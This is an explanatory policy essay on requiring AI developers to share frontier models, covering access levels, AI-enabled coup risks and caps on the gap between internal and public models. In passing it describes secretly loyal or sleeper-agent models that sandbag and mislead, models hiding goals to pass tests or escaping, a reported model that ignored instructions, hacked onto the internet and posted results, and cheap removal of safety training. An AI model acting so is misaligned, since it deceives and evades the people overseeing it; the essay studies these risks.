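# Requiring AI developers to share their most capable systems, as a guard against exclusive control

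## What it means to share an AI capability, and with whom

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, and each company largely decides who else may use its models. Capability sharing means letting outsiders use such a model by offering it as an online service, giving them a copy, or publishing it. Several researchers and policy writers want to make sharing compulsory, at least for the strongest models. They fear exclusive control, where one developer, or a few people within it, can use a decisive AI capability that nobody else can use. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might use AI to seize a country, identifies exclusive access as one of the main dangers and sharing as one of the remedies.

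"Sharing" an AI capability can mean very different things. A developer might give an official a summary of test results or let a stranger download the whole model, but only the stranger could then use the model. A rough understanding of how models are made helps explain why.

### Training, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a network of simple calculating units, with a number called a weight on every connection between them. During training, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets something wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of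 dollars. The developer then trains the model further to do particular kinds of work and to refuse dangerous requests.

Training an AI model produces, in effect, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Running it, which is called inference, costs a single user far less than it cost the developer to make the model, although recent models have raised the cost of inference because they work through a problem in many steps before they answer.

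Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. Some are in the weights, as a trained tendency to refuse, while others run on the developer's servers. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added separate AI systems called classifiers that screen requests. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, requests that the classifiers flag as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry go to a less capable model instead. Anyone who copied Fable 5's weights would get the model without that screening.

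Developers also use their own models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often use versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model read the company's private code or start training runs, which no customer could do.

A developer always has a better model before anyone else does, partly because somebody has to have a model in order to test it, which no law can change. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside their companies before release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary on unreleased systems. By the time customers receive one, work on its successor is usually under way. Developers also have a commercial reason to hold on to a model for longer, since one that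 speeds up AI research may be worth more as a private tool than as a product that rivals can buy. So the internal–public gap, the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one outsiders can use, never closes completely. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI had a model with gold-medal results in competition mathematics that it was not going to release for months.

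### Levels of sharing

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to an AI system, from fully closed to fully open, and draws attention to the tension between concentrating power and mitigating risk. The scale was meant for developers choosing how to release a product. A scale for compulsory sharing needs an additional level at each end, the lowest for sharing only information about the system and the highest for sharing the training methods.

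Information about a model includes what it can do, who uses it and for what, and how much computing power goes into it. Two 2025 state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to share some of this information. As Kwon and Casper explain, both make large developers send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state doesn't get the underlying test data, so it can't verify the summary. Officials who read the summary can warn others or draft a bill, but reading it does not let them use the model. The developer can't take back what officials have learned, and a leaked summary could show thieves which company has something worth stealing.

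With hosted access, the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and outsiders send it requests. Most people use frontier models this way. Toh and Jain (2026) write in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that after release the host can still monitor use, limit its volume, cut off a user, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, or discontinue the model. Hosts can also withdraw access abruptly, as Anthropic did when it suspended customers' access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, which it later restored.

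Under hosted access, outsiders can copy some of a model's capability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this to Claude, and it now keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some hosts also let customers train a model further through the online service, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. The host can at least detect this and close the account.

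Ordinary hosted access may also not include the capability that people are worried about. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but in Anthropic's own tests, which did not include attempts to get around the safeguards, classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. The public could therefore use a frontier model without the one ability that set it apart.

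Trusted access addresses this by giving vetted users a hosted model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that checks who the applicant is, then relaxes the filters for defensive work such as finding vulnerabilities or analysing malware. It still blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group gets GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, with stricter verification and monitoring. OpenAI intended this model to be more permissive than the standard one, but not much more capable.

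The developer decides how many people get trusted access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's widening tiers with the roughly 40 organisations to which Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic was still restricting the more permissive of its two newest models to certain US organisations. The developer can withdraw trusted access as easily as any other hosted service. The weak point is the user, who may pass on what the model produces or lose control of an account. AI Frontiers recounts that in July 2025 a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

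Much more changes when a chosen institution holds a copy of the weights. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, its supercomputer on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. The model was a shared resource for scientists at three laboratories, under a contract that OpenAI had announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. Such an institution can keep its questions private and, depending on the contract, modify the model. The developer does not control the machine, so it has to rely on the contract if it wants the copy back.

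The model itself can now leak, and every additional site holding a copy must be defended. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. They also report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief could then remove the model's safeguards.

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone download them. People can then run the model on private data, adapt it to a neglected language, or study how it works. They can also remove its trained refusals. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Once the weights are public, little is left to leak, though Bengio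 and colleagues point out that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Training methods are the code, data and know-how a developer uses to make its models. A copy of the weights soon becomes outdated, but someone with the methods and enough chips can build the successor. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let the US Department of Energy demand code and training data as well as weights. Knowledge of training methods cannot be revoked once shared, and people carry it in their heads as well as in files. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design their models. Methods are not always the most dangerous thing to share, because they are of little use to a recipient without many chips, while a published model is useful to a great many people at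 once.

### Recipients and legal instruments

The choice of recipient matters as much as the level of access. Government safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities, are the least controversial recipients. The UK's AI Security Institute briefly attacked the safeguards of Fable 5 and, Anthropic says, made progress towards a general way around them. But permission to test a model does not cover other uses, and an institute with two weeks of testing access cannot counterbalance a company that has the model all year.

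Other recipients would use the model in their own work. An army could use it for planning, and would be the most alarming body to have sole access. The proposals include legislatures and courts for that reason, since they could not oversee an executive that has such tools without comparable ones of their own. Allied governments similarly object to depending on another country's companies. Rival developers could sell services built on the model and use it to improve their own models, so a developer would choose them last. Independent researchers would look for flaws. Sharing the model with the public would give it to all of these groups, as well as to criminals and hostile states.

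Forethought would match recipients to the particular ability rather than to the model as a whole:

- Several government bodies would oversee military capabilities, which few others would get.
- Cyber capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems.
- Employees and auditors would share the capability to do AI research, so that nobody could secretly build a loyalty to one person into a model without others being able to detect it.
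- Help with strategy would go to almost everyone, and where that was too risky, at least to all political parties and some foreign governments.

Forethought thinks developers could make most capabilities public with negligible risk. But a general-purpose model has many of these capabilities in one set of weights, so sharing some and withholding others works only while someone hosts the model and filters what each user may ask.

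A government can compel any of these forms of sharing by statute, or by requiring a licence to train or operate large models and attaching a duty to share. As a customer, it can write access into a procurement contract. Competition authorities and courts can order a dominant firm to deal with its rivals. The state can also offer a legal privilege in exchange for sharing, as it does with patents, which give inventors a temporary monopoly for publishing their inventions. Forethought's rule of thumb is that laws are hard to establish and remove, while company policies are easy to establish and remove. It regards contracts between governments and AI companies as especially practical. However, a contract benefits the parties that sign it, and the agreement that put o3 in Los Alamos did not give access to Congress or OpenAI's competitors.

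Somebody must also decide which models the duty covers. Toh and Jain compare three options. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast, but nobody checks the classifications. Legislators can set a threshold, as the European Union has done for the computing power used in training. This is authoritative but slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies each model on the evidence.

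Existing law does not make sharing compulsory. Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act, the two state laws and the federal bill as they stood in January 2026. All four deal with information and evaluation, and none would require a developer to let outsiders use its best internal model for their own purposes.

### Hidden and open monopolies

Exclusive control can be a hidden monopoly, in which other people do not know the capability exists, or an open monopoly, in which they know about it but cannot use it.

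Internal deployment makes a hidden monopoly possible. Outsiders learn about a model on sale because customers complain about it, researchers probe it and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper observe that a model used only internally produces no such signals, so regulators learn only what the company chooses to tell them. This weakens even strong legal powers. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a developer's weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask, so a duty to share also requires a duty to disclose.

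Disclosure does much less to counter a monopoly that is held openly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and explained that the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for a wide release. A bank that read the announcement could hurry its software updates, but it could not use the model to search its own systems for flaws unless it was among the chosen organisations. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the rollout as a useful precedent for protecting critical organisations before a wider release, but criticises the fact that a small number of private actors decided who could prepare. Forethought lists transparency and shared access as separate measures for much the same reason. Publicity does give outsiders the chance to object, legislate or build something comparable, but the monopoly remains while they do so.

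### The positions and the disputed questions

Some proposals would give several independent institutions access to the strongest models, so that no company or branch of government has exclusive access. Others would leave the list of recipients open and limit how far a developer's internal models may get ahead of its public ones. Advocates of open weights would publish the models, and some competition lawyers would order developers to give rivals access, for payment if necessary. People who fear proliferation (the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors) more than monopoly would keep the strongest models restricted. Under benefit sharing, outsiders would receive money, medicines or services that the models make possible, but no control over the models.

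These positions differ on four questions. Can anyone verify that the model a developer shares is its best one? Does sharing a model that can do AI research give more people the means to build the next one? How useful is equal access to a recipient with a small fraction of the developer's computing power? And does giving governments the models, or letting them decide who else receives them, spread power or concentrate it?

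## The case for sharing with several independent institutions

People who seize power have always needed a great deal of help. A general needs soldiers who will follow him and other officers who will stand aside. A president who wants to get rid of the courts and the legislature needs civil servants, police and supporters to go along with each step. In Forethought's April 2025 study of AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think advanced AI could do the work of all these people. They want several independent institutions to have access to frontier models before anyone can use AI to seize power without that help.

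They have in mind AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. They say the systems of 2025 fell far short of this.

### How the need for help limits a usurper

In an interview with Filan (2025) on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson based his account of military coups on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so in a crisis they back whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore have to convince everyone that the outcome is already settled. They capture a radio station and announce that the army is with them, or they call in the senior officers, tell them they have all agreed to a coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way if the rest can't tell how many others oppose the coup.

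Keeping power is harder than taking it. Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power to a more democratic one. An elected leader who dismantles the checks on his office, as happened in Venezuela, needs an ideology that supporters can rally behind, and this limits what he can openly do.

AI workers would loosen these limits. Forethought cites a forecast that by 2030 the largest AI company will have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion workers around the clock. Even a million would be enough to staff a large civil service. If robots and drones replaced soldiers, a leader could stage a coup without winning over any troops. Strikes would lose most of their force,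 and the leader would no longer need even the people who had helped with the coup.

### What exclusive control adds

Some AI systems might openly obey one leader, which Forethought calls singular loyalty. Others might have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Exclusive control is a separate danger, since a model that is honest about whom it obeys could still be dangerous because only a few people can give it orders.

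Forethought claims that a small group with advanced AI would still struggle to take over a country if everyone else had the same capabilities, because the others could keep it in check. Suppose a company's leaders had the only model that could find flaws in hundreds of military computer systems at once. They might take over armed drones before the army's engineers knew the flaws existed. With a similar model, the engineers could already have found and fixed many of the flaws. Similarly, if a president's advisers used a model to find a gap in the constitution's safeguards, opposition lawyers with access to the same model could find the gap too and warn the courts.

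None of this rests on experiments, and Forethought admits that nobody knows how far AI will outdo people at strategy or politics. Davidson told Filan that persuasive AI seemed closer than he had expected. He recalled a study, which Filan believed was from the University of Zurich, where AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum ranked near the top for persuasiveness. He expected strategic planning to come later because models can't easily get feedback on whether a political plan worked. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up".

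Sharing also leaves much of the problem unsolved. Davidson thinks a president could stage a coup without having better AI than anyone else, by insisting that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. Opponents with equally good models could point out the danger, but they couldn't install their own software on the army's robots. Davidson is much less sure that plotters with exclusive control of the best AI could succeed without loyal systems in the army or government, unless they could secretly build an automated arms factory. He thinks they would most likely ask their superior model how to get loyal systems adopted. Sharing would therefore help most early on, while people can still argue about what the army should buy and whose orders it should follow.

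### Between companies and within them

As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Forethought expects this group to shrink. One forecast put the cost of the largest training run above a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and governments might merge the companies' work into one national project. A company that automates its own research could also pull far ahead. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. In that case, a four-month lead would be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

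Forethought also lists reasons to expect more competition, though it considers them weaker overall. In its data, four groups trained the most expensive models before 2020, and over twenty have done so since. The Chinese company DeepSeek also came close to the leaders with relatively little computing power.

Access may also narrow inside each company. Many employees can now use versions with few safeguards. The company will probably restrict those versions as they become more dangerous. But a chief executive could demand an exemption to get more work done, and a head of state could demand one on grounds of national security. Once AI systems do the research, most human researchers will have no obvious need for the best model. The people in charge also allocate computing power, which can greatly improve a model's performance. OpenAI's o1 model went from around 20% to around 80% on a mathematics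 competition when it had more computing power to work through the problems.

The two kinds of concentration need different remedies. Competition between three companies does little to stop the chief executive of one from keeping its best model to himself, and a company that gives every employee its best model may still be years ahead of everyone outside.

### What Forethought recommends

Forethought argues most firmly that nobody should have sole use of a dangerous capability. When capabilities in strategy and other general intellectual work are too risky to make public, it wants other trusted groups to get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. These groups could include the company's board, many of its employees, auditors, regulators, legislators from several parties, friendly governments, journalists and academics. Rival developers are not on the list,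 and they matter to the argument mainly because they make comparable models of their own.

The security exceptions for military and cyber capabilities still apply. An AI company can give some staff early access to cyber capabilities to defend its own systems, but those staff shouldn't include its executives or the people who do the last stage of training, who are best placed to plant a secret loyalty. If trusted outsiders can't use a capability, they should at least see the logs of how others use it. Forethought also considers locking everybody out, but warns that this works only if nobody can get around the lock, since one person who got around it would have exclusive control.

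Developers could do much of this voluntarily, but Forethought wants governments to require it through procurement, regulation and legislation. It also wants the legislature to have its own technical staff, so that the executive isn't the only branch that understands the models.

Sharing would be one measure among several:

- Developers would write rules against helping with a coup, train their models to follow them, and let independent groups try to break them.
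- Auditors would look for secret loyalties, with access to the inside of the model, its training data and ideally the code behind it.
- Companies would disclose the abilities and uses of their internal models.
- The law would protect employees who report wrongdoing, in case the other measures fail.

It is especially important for the company to disclose how it uses the model, because an oversight body that has the model but no usage logs can learn what the company could do with it but not what the company is doing.

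Davidson told Filan that these recommendations were at "a very high level". Somebody still has to decide which bodies should receive the models, and he would like people to draft the contracts between governments and AI companies.

### A cyber model in two more hands

Suppose a developer uses a model internally to find software flaws, and a law requires the developer to share the same model with a legislature's oversight office and a rival developer.

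Until now the office could read the developer's reports, call witnesses and hire consultants with weaker tools. With the model, it can find and fix security flaws in its own network that might have let the developer or the president's staff read its files. Forethought puts overseers among the first organisations to secure. The office can also test claims. If the developer testifies that the model can't break into a certain kind of system, the staff can build a replica and have the model try. If the defence ministry wants to buy drones and the law lets the office see their software, the office can check it for flaws before the ministry signs the contract.

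The office still needs legal powers to make the ministry fix anything, and logs to find out what the developer has done with the model. The developer may also be able to see which systems the office is worried about, unless the office holds its own copy of the weights.

A rival company can use the leader's model to protect itself. Forethought worries that a leading company could sabotage its competitors' training runs, or even make their models secretly loyal to itself. With the leader's model, the rival can search its own systems for the weaknesses that the leader would find. Its staff also know how to examine AI systems, so they can look for hidden behaviour in the shared model and give the defence ministry a second opinion from a company with a motive to find fault. But the rival might also use the model to look for holes in the leader's systems, or train its own model on the outputs.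 Forethought would have several parties monitor even defensive work, and suggests that several people oversee the search for flaws, so that nobody is the only person to know about an important one.

The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview got this kind of help, but only because Anthropic chose them. Under a law like the one in the example, the legislature's office would get the model whether or not the developer liked being overseen.

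### Collusion and competence

The recipients might help someone seize power instead of stopping them. Sharing with both the ministry and the oversight office would amount to sharing with one institution if the same party controlled both. When Filan asked why arms manufacturers don't stage coups with their own weapons, Davidson said that soldiers have to operate the weapons and that several suppliers would all have to collude. AI could weaken both protections, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and the army might buy all its AI from one to three companies.

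In Singh's account of coups, a usurper doesn't need everyone to collude, as long as the others hesitate. Davidson applies this to military AI, arguing that if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% could win. Sharing with many institutions is therefore poor protection if they all answer to the same person, or if none of them has decided beforehand what it would do in an emergency.

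Many recipients would also lack the skill to use what they receive. Forethought relies on independent auditors to check the technical claims for officials who can't. The model would supply some of the missing expertise, an advantage over earlier kinds of oversight, because a small office could use it to read more code than its staff ever could. But an auditor with weaker AI than the company may miss what the company has hidden, so Forethought wants auditors to have the best AI research capabilities too, despite the risk of spreading them. The office would also need to be able to trust the model's advice about the company that made it.

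### Secretly loyal models

If the shared model is secretly loyal to its maker, each new copy extends the maker's influence. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey him and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation builds the one after it, and an army eventually buys the resulting systems. These models could also deliberately perform badly for everyone except the chief executive and give his opponents misleading advice. An oversight office with such a model would be worse off than one without, because it would wrongly believe its checks had worked.

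Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations. Davidson told Filan that a company would currently find it very hard to give a model a well-hidden loyalty without being caught. Models are unreliable, employees might run their own tests, and the training data leave a record.

One argument for sharing is that giving outsiders a copy to inspect would discourage companies from building secret loyalties into their models, because a company can't know what tests people will invent in the next five years. If every developer had to deposit its weights in a secure store, no developer could destroy the evidence later, provided somebody could confirm that the stored copy matched the model in use.

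Relying on the model is riskier than inspecting it, and Davidson proposes reducing that risk by involving a second developer. If two companies train their models separately, each could use its own to examine the other's. One company's model might operate a military robot while the other's had the power to shut the robot down. Giving ten institutions the same model wouldn't provide this check, because every copy would have the same hidden faults. Forethought makes a similar point about weapons, arguing that buying from several arms makers helps little if they all use the same company's AI to design their products.

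Sharing with several institutions works properly only if at least two developers have models of similar quality, and Forethought expects that kind of competition to shrink.

### More holders, more possible usurpers

Everyone who receives the model might also misuse it. Whether sharing lowers the risk depends on how quickly each holder's chance of success falls as the number of holders rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a single holder has a 5% chance of attempting a coup, and an attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding. The risk of a successful coup is then 2%. With five holders, each just as likely to try, the risk is lower only if an attempt's chance of success falls below about 8%.

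Forethought's argument implies that a capability loses much of its value to its holder when others have it too. That seems reasonable for strategy and persuasion, since a good election plan is worth much less when the other side has one as good. It is less convincing for weapons, because a holder can kill a great many people without being ahead of anyone. Forethought's security exceptions match this distinction fairly closely.

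Recipients also differ in how much power they have apart from the model. An audit office, unlike a general, has no troops to use alongside a frontier model. If most recipients have little power of their own, sharing adds more people who can raise the alarm than people who could take over.

Davidson also thinks coups deserve more worry than terrorism using AI, although he told Filan that he hadn't compared them in depth. Many people want more power, including some who will run AI projects, while very few want to kill everyone. Nearly everyone with power also has a reason to stop those few. Someone who accepts this argument will tolerate slightly more proliferation to avoid exclusive control. People who favor restricting the strongest models tend to worry more about terrorism than about coups.

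### Several rivals or one supervised holder

Several developers with comparable systems may race and cut corners. Forethought concedes that a single national project could reduce racing, spend more on safety and better protect the weights from foreign theft. This objection to sharing is stronger given Forethought's own account of how coups might happen, in which armies that fear falling behind may rush AI into service without checking whom it obeys. Rivalry makes that fear worse.

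It still recommends against centralising unless other risks make that necessary. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would know enough to audit it, and any AI the project used to audit itself might be compromised. A project without competitors would also have less reason to share its best models with customers. The government and the army would depend on a single supplier, so the same hidden fault could be in everything they bought.

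When Filan asked about a government project, Davidson said he thought a carefully designed one could make a coup less likely than it is now, because so little restrains either the companies or a president who demands models without safeguards. But he would prefer several projects under regulation. He also thought two separate companies would provide much of the protection, so the proposal doesn't require a large number of rival developers.

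If a country did centralise AI development in one project, Forethought would want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations to oversee it. The legislature might approve the most senior appointments, and several private firms could get licences to adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Formal rules would require the project to share its capabilities. This arrangement has a partial precedent in the Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint committee of Americans, Britons and Canadians to manage the development of nuclear weapons.

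The supervisors of a single project would have no comparable outside model to check it with. Rival developers provide that check, but only while their models are about equally capable. If one developer pulled four months ahead just as AI took over its research, the country would still end up with a single holder of the most capable AI, and might have no supervisors in place.

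## Limiting how far internal models may run ahead of public ones

Capping the gap between a developer's internal and public models avoids the need to choose which institutions get access. The developer could build any model it liked, but its staff could use one much better than the public models only for a short time.

### Who wants a cap

Several writers want a smaller gap between internal and public models, though none of them has drafted a rule. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, the plan's near-term policies include trying to limit this gap. The reviewer objects to much of the plan but likes this part, because it would help outsiders understand AI and share in its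 benefits.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on the group's blog for less polished pieces, suggests a stricter version in a footnote. The author thinks that once a model can do all or nearly all of AI research by itself, companies should release it to the public before using it for that research.

Other proposals would close the gap for particular outsiders. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, wanted companies to promise at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. *Model access for third-parties* (2026) argues for "model access parity" between a company's employees and outside safety researchers, auditors and similar groups, and sets aside the public, governments and trailing developers. The scheme in *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* would benefit rivals most,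 because a developer that put a model to internal use "must also serve that model to researchers at other labs". The author hopes that companies would then see less to gain from racing to automate their research.

No legislature seems to have a bill for a cap before it, so the terms are still a matter of design.

### Time, capability or kind

A time cap would require a developer to release a model within, say, six months of first using it internally. A capability cap would bar the developer from using a model that scored more than a set number of points above the best public model on an agreed index. A cap on specific abilities, such as finding software flaws, would bar staff from using those abilities until outsiders had them too.

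The time cap is the easiest to write because it needs only dates. But how much progress a six-month gap allows depends on how fast the field is moving. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score had recently been growing by about 15 points a year. At that rate, a six-month gap equals 7 to 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. At 30 points a year, the same six months would allow a gap of 15 points.

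Another common measure is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In August 2025 AI Frontiers cited a doubling time of roughly seven months, which would let an internal model six months ahead do tasks about 1.8 times as long as the public one could. In 2026 two forecasters at the AI Futures Project lowered their estimates of the doubling time to 4 and 4.5 months. At four months, the factor is 2.8. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which makes the factor about 4.

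A commenter on *If the trend toward long periods of internal-only deployment continues* pointed out that the capability gap between internal and public models could grow a lot while the delay in months stayed the same. A time cap therefore becomes less restrictive as progress speeds up, even if every developer obeys it. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* describes how insiders would see continuous improvement while outsiders would see it arrive in jumps.

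*Model access for third-parties* estimates the effect of a six-month delay in access, using a forecast by the AI Futures Project. In June 2028 the best internal model speeds up software research 2.8 times, and the author guesses that a model six months older would speed it up 1.5 times. By May 2029 the two figures are 1,700 and 9. These estimates are very rough, and the author expects them to overstate the gap because many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less than software research. Still, they imply that the same delay would leave outsiders working at a little over half the developer's speed in June 2028 and almost 200 times slower than the developer by May 2029.

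A capability cap works the opposite way. With a limit of five points, a developer whose models improved by 15 points a year would have to release one every four months. At 30 points a year, it would have to release one every two months. The deadlines would be closest together when each new model differed most from the last and testers had the most to learn about it.

This kind of cap also needs an index that works on unreleased models and that developers accept. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* describes Jakub Pachocki's November 2026 proposal that companies agree not to pass common limits, based partly on perplexity, until they can understand and monitor their models better. He gave no number, and he meant a ceiling for everybody, not a limit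 on the gap between insiders and outsiders. Perplexity alone would also be a poor measure of that gap, because developers add many practical skills after a model has learned to predict text, so two models with similar perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do.

An internal model might score only three points higher than public ones overall and still be the only one able to break into hospital networks, a difference that a single score would not show. A cap in kind deals with this directly, and it best fits the worry about exclusive control, which concerns particular decisive abilities. It is also the hardest cap to enforce. The same model writes a company's billing software and its training code, so the cap would have to govern what staff ask the model to do. A law could combine the forms, for example by requiring release after six months or once the internal model leads by five points,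 whichever came first, with extra rules for cyber capabilities and AI research.

### How large the gap has been

Outside evaluators test some models before release, but nobody seems to regularly publish scores for the best model each company uses internally. Kokotajlo proposed that companies post their best internal results on a public leaderboard. For now, the evidence of how far internal models are ahead of public ones consists mostly of dates, most of them from the companies.

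Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* reports that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept o1 secret for ten months. OpenAI had a finished GPT-4 to itself for less than seven months, since further training and safety tests took up part of that time. The delay for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less clear. Amodei said only that its training took place 9 to 12 months before his statement, and a commenter's estimates of the delay ranged from two to nine months, depending on which of two versions Amodei meant.

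Redwood Research thought competition had since led companies to release models fairly soon after testing them. Even so, informed guesses by outsiders still put the typical gap between internal and public models at several months. Kokotajlo guessed three to nine months in 2025, and *Model access for third-parties* gave a range of three to six in July 2026.

OpenAI's gold-medal mathematics model of 2025 showed that the best internal model could be well ahead of public ones in at least one field. AI Frontiers' account also describes Gemini for Google, an internal coding assistant that Google's engineers used. It was trained on the company's private data and had no planned release. A cap that dealt only with late releases would not cover tools like this.

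Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's staff had the first version from 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues found in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that the model was in internal use for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Selected organisations got it next. In June the public got Fable 5, a restricted model of the same class, but soon lost it when the US government imposed an export control. The gap between internal use and release was therefore about six weeks if the announcement counts as release, more than three months if the restricted version counts, and longer still if the public must be able to use the ability that made the model famous.

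The mathematical results of 2026 are impressive but provide little evidence of how long companies had been using the models behind them. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model made headlines for its results. In July, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* reported that OpenAI had pulled the model back over safety concerns, including that it had ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Staff had therefore been using it for at least about two months without a release. In November, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* relayed claims that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of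 other results. Mathematicians can check a published proof without access to the model, but they can't tell from it how much help the model received, how long the company had been using it, or whether it was equally far ahead at anything else.

### Releasing sooner or using later

A company can narrow the gap between its internal and public models by giving outsiders a model earlier or by delaying its own use of it. Most public debate is about the release date, but *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this is the wrong date to worry about.

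If a company uses a model to do the research for a better one, the older model may pass on hidden goals of its own, as well as the secret loyalties that Forethought fears. By the time the company tests the newer model for public release, that model may be able to pass while hiding its goals, or to outmanoeuvre the people who would hold it back. It might also escape, or a thief might steal the weights and release them. Delaying public release does nothing about the research that shaped the model, and it keeps outsiders from learning what such systems can do. The author tentatively advises delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use. The author thinks a limited release to chosen partners would miss most of the benefit.

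This argument is strongest for models that do AI research with little supervision. Staff still check and rewrite much of what a weaker model produces, so it has fewer chances to pass anything on. The author concedes that internal use might help a company judge whether its model is trustworthy, but would prefer that the company first try the model on work with lower stakes than AI research.

In November 2026 Anthropic agreed to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The restriction covers only that kind of research, so staff can test the new model and work on its safety from the first day. Amodei called the delay an experiment and said that the period might grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)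 called for a federal law with five elements, including speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors.

Amodei proposed that the law set a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. According to The National, this would give researchers more time for safety testing and better security. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported his view that even a limited delay keeps a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. It also mentioned METR findings, published that month, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as they would have without it.

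Amodei's stated purpose for the wait is safety. He did not present it as a way to put outsiders on equal terms with the company, and the reported rule does not oblige Anthropic to release a model. The wait still affects the gap between internal and public models. If a company usually releases a model three months after training it, a 14-day wait leaves its researchers two and a half months of exclusive use, while a 90-day wait means they start using it for research at about the time customers get it. At 15 of Epoch's points a year, 14 days is worth about 0.6 points and 60 to 90 days is worth 2.5 to 3.7.

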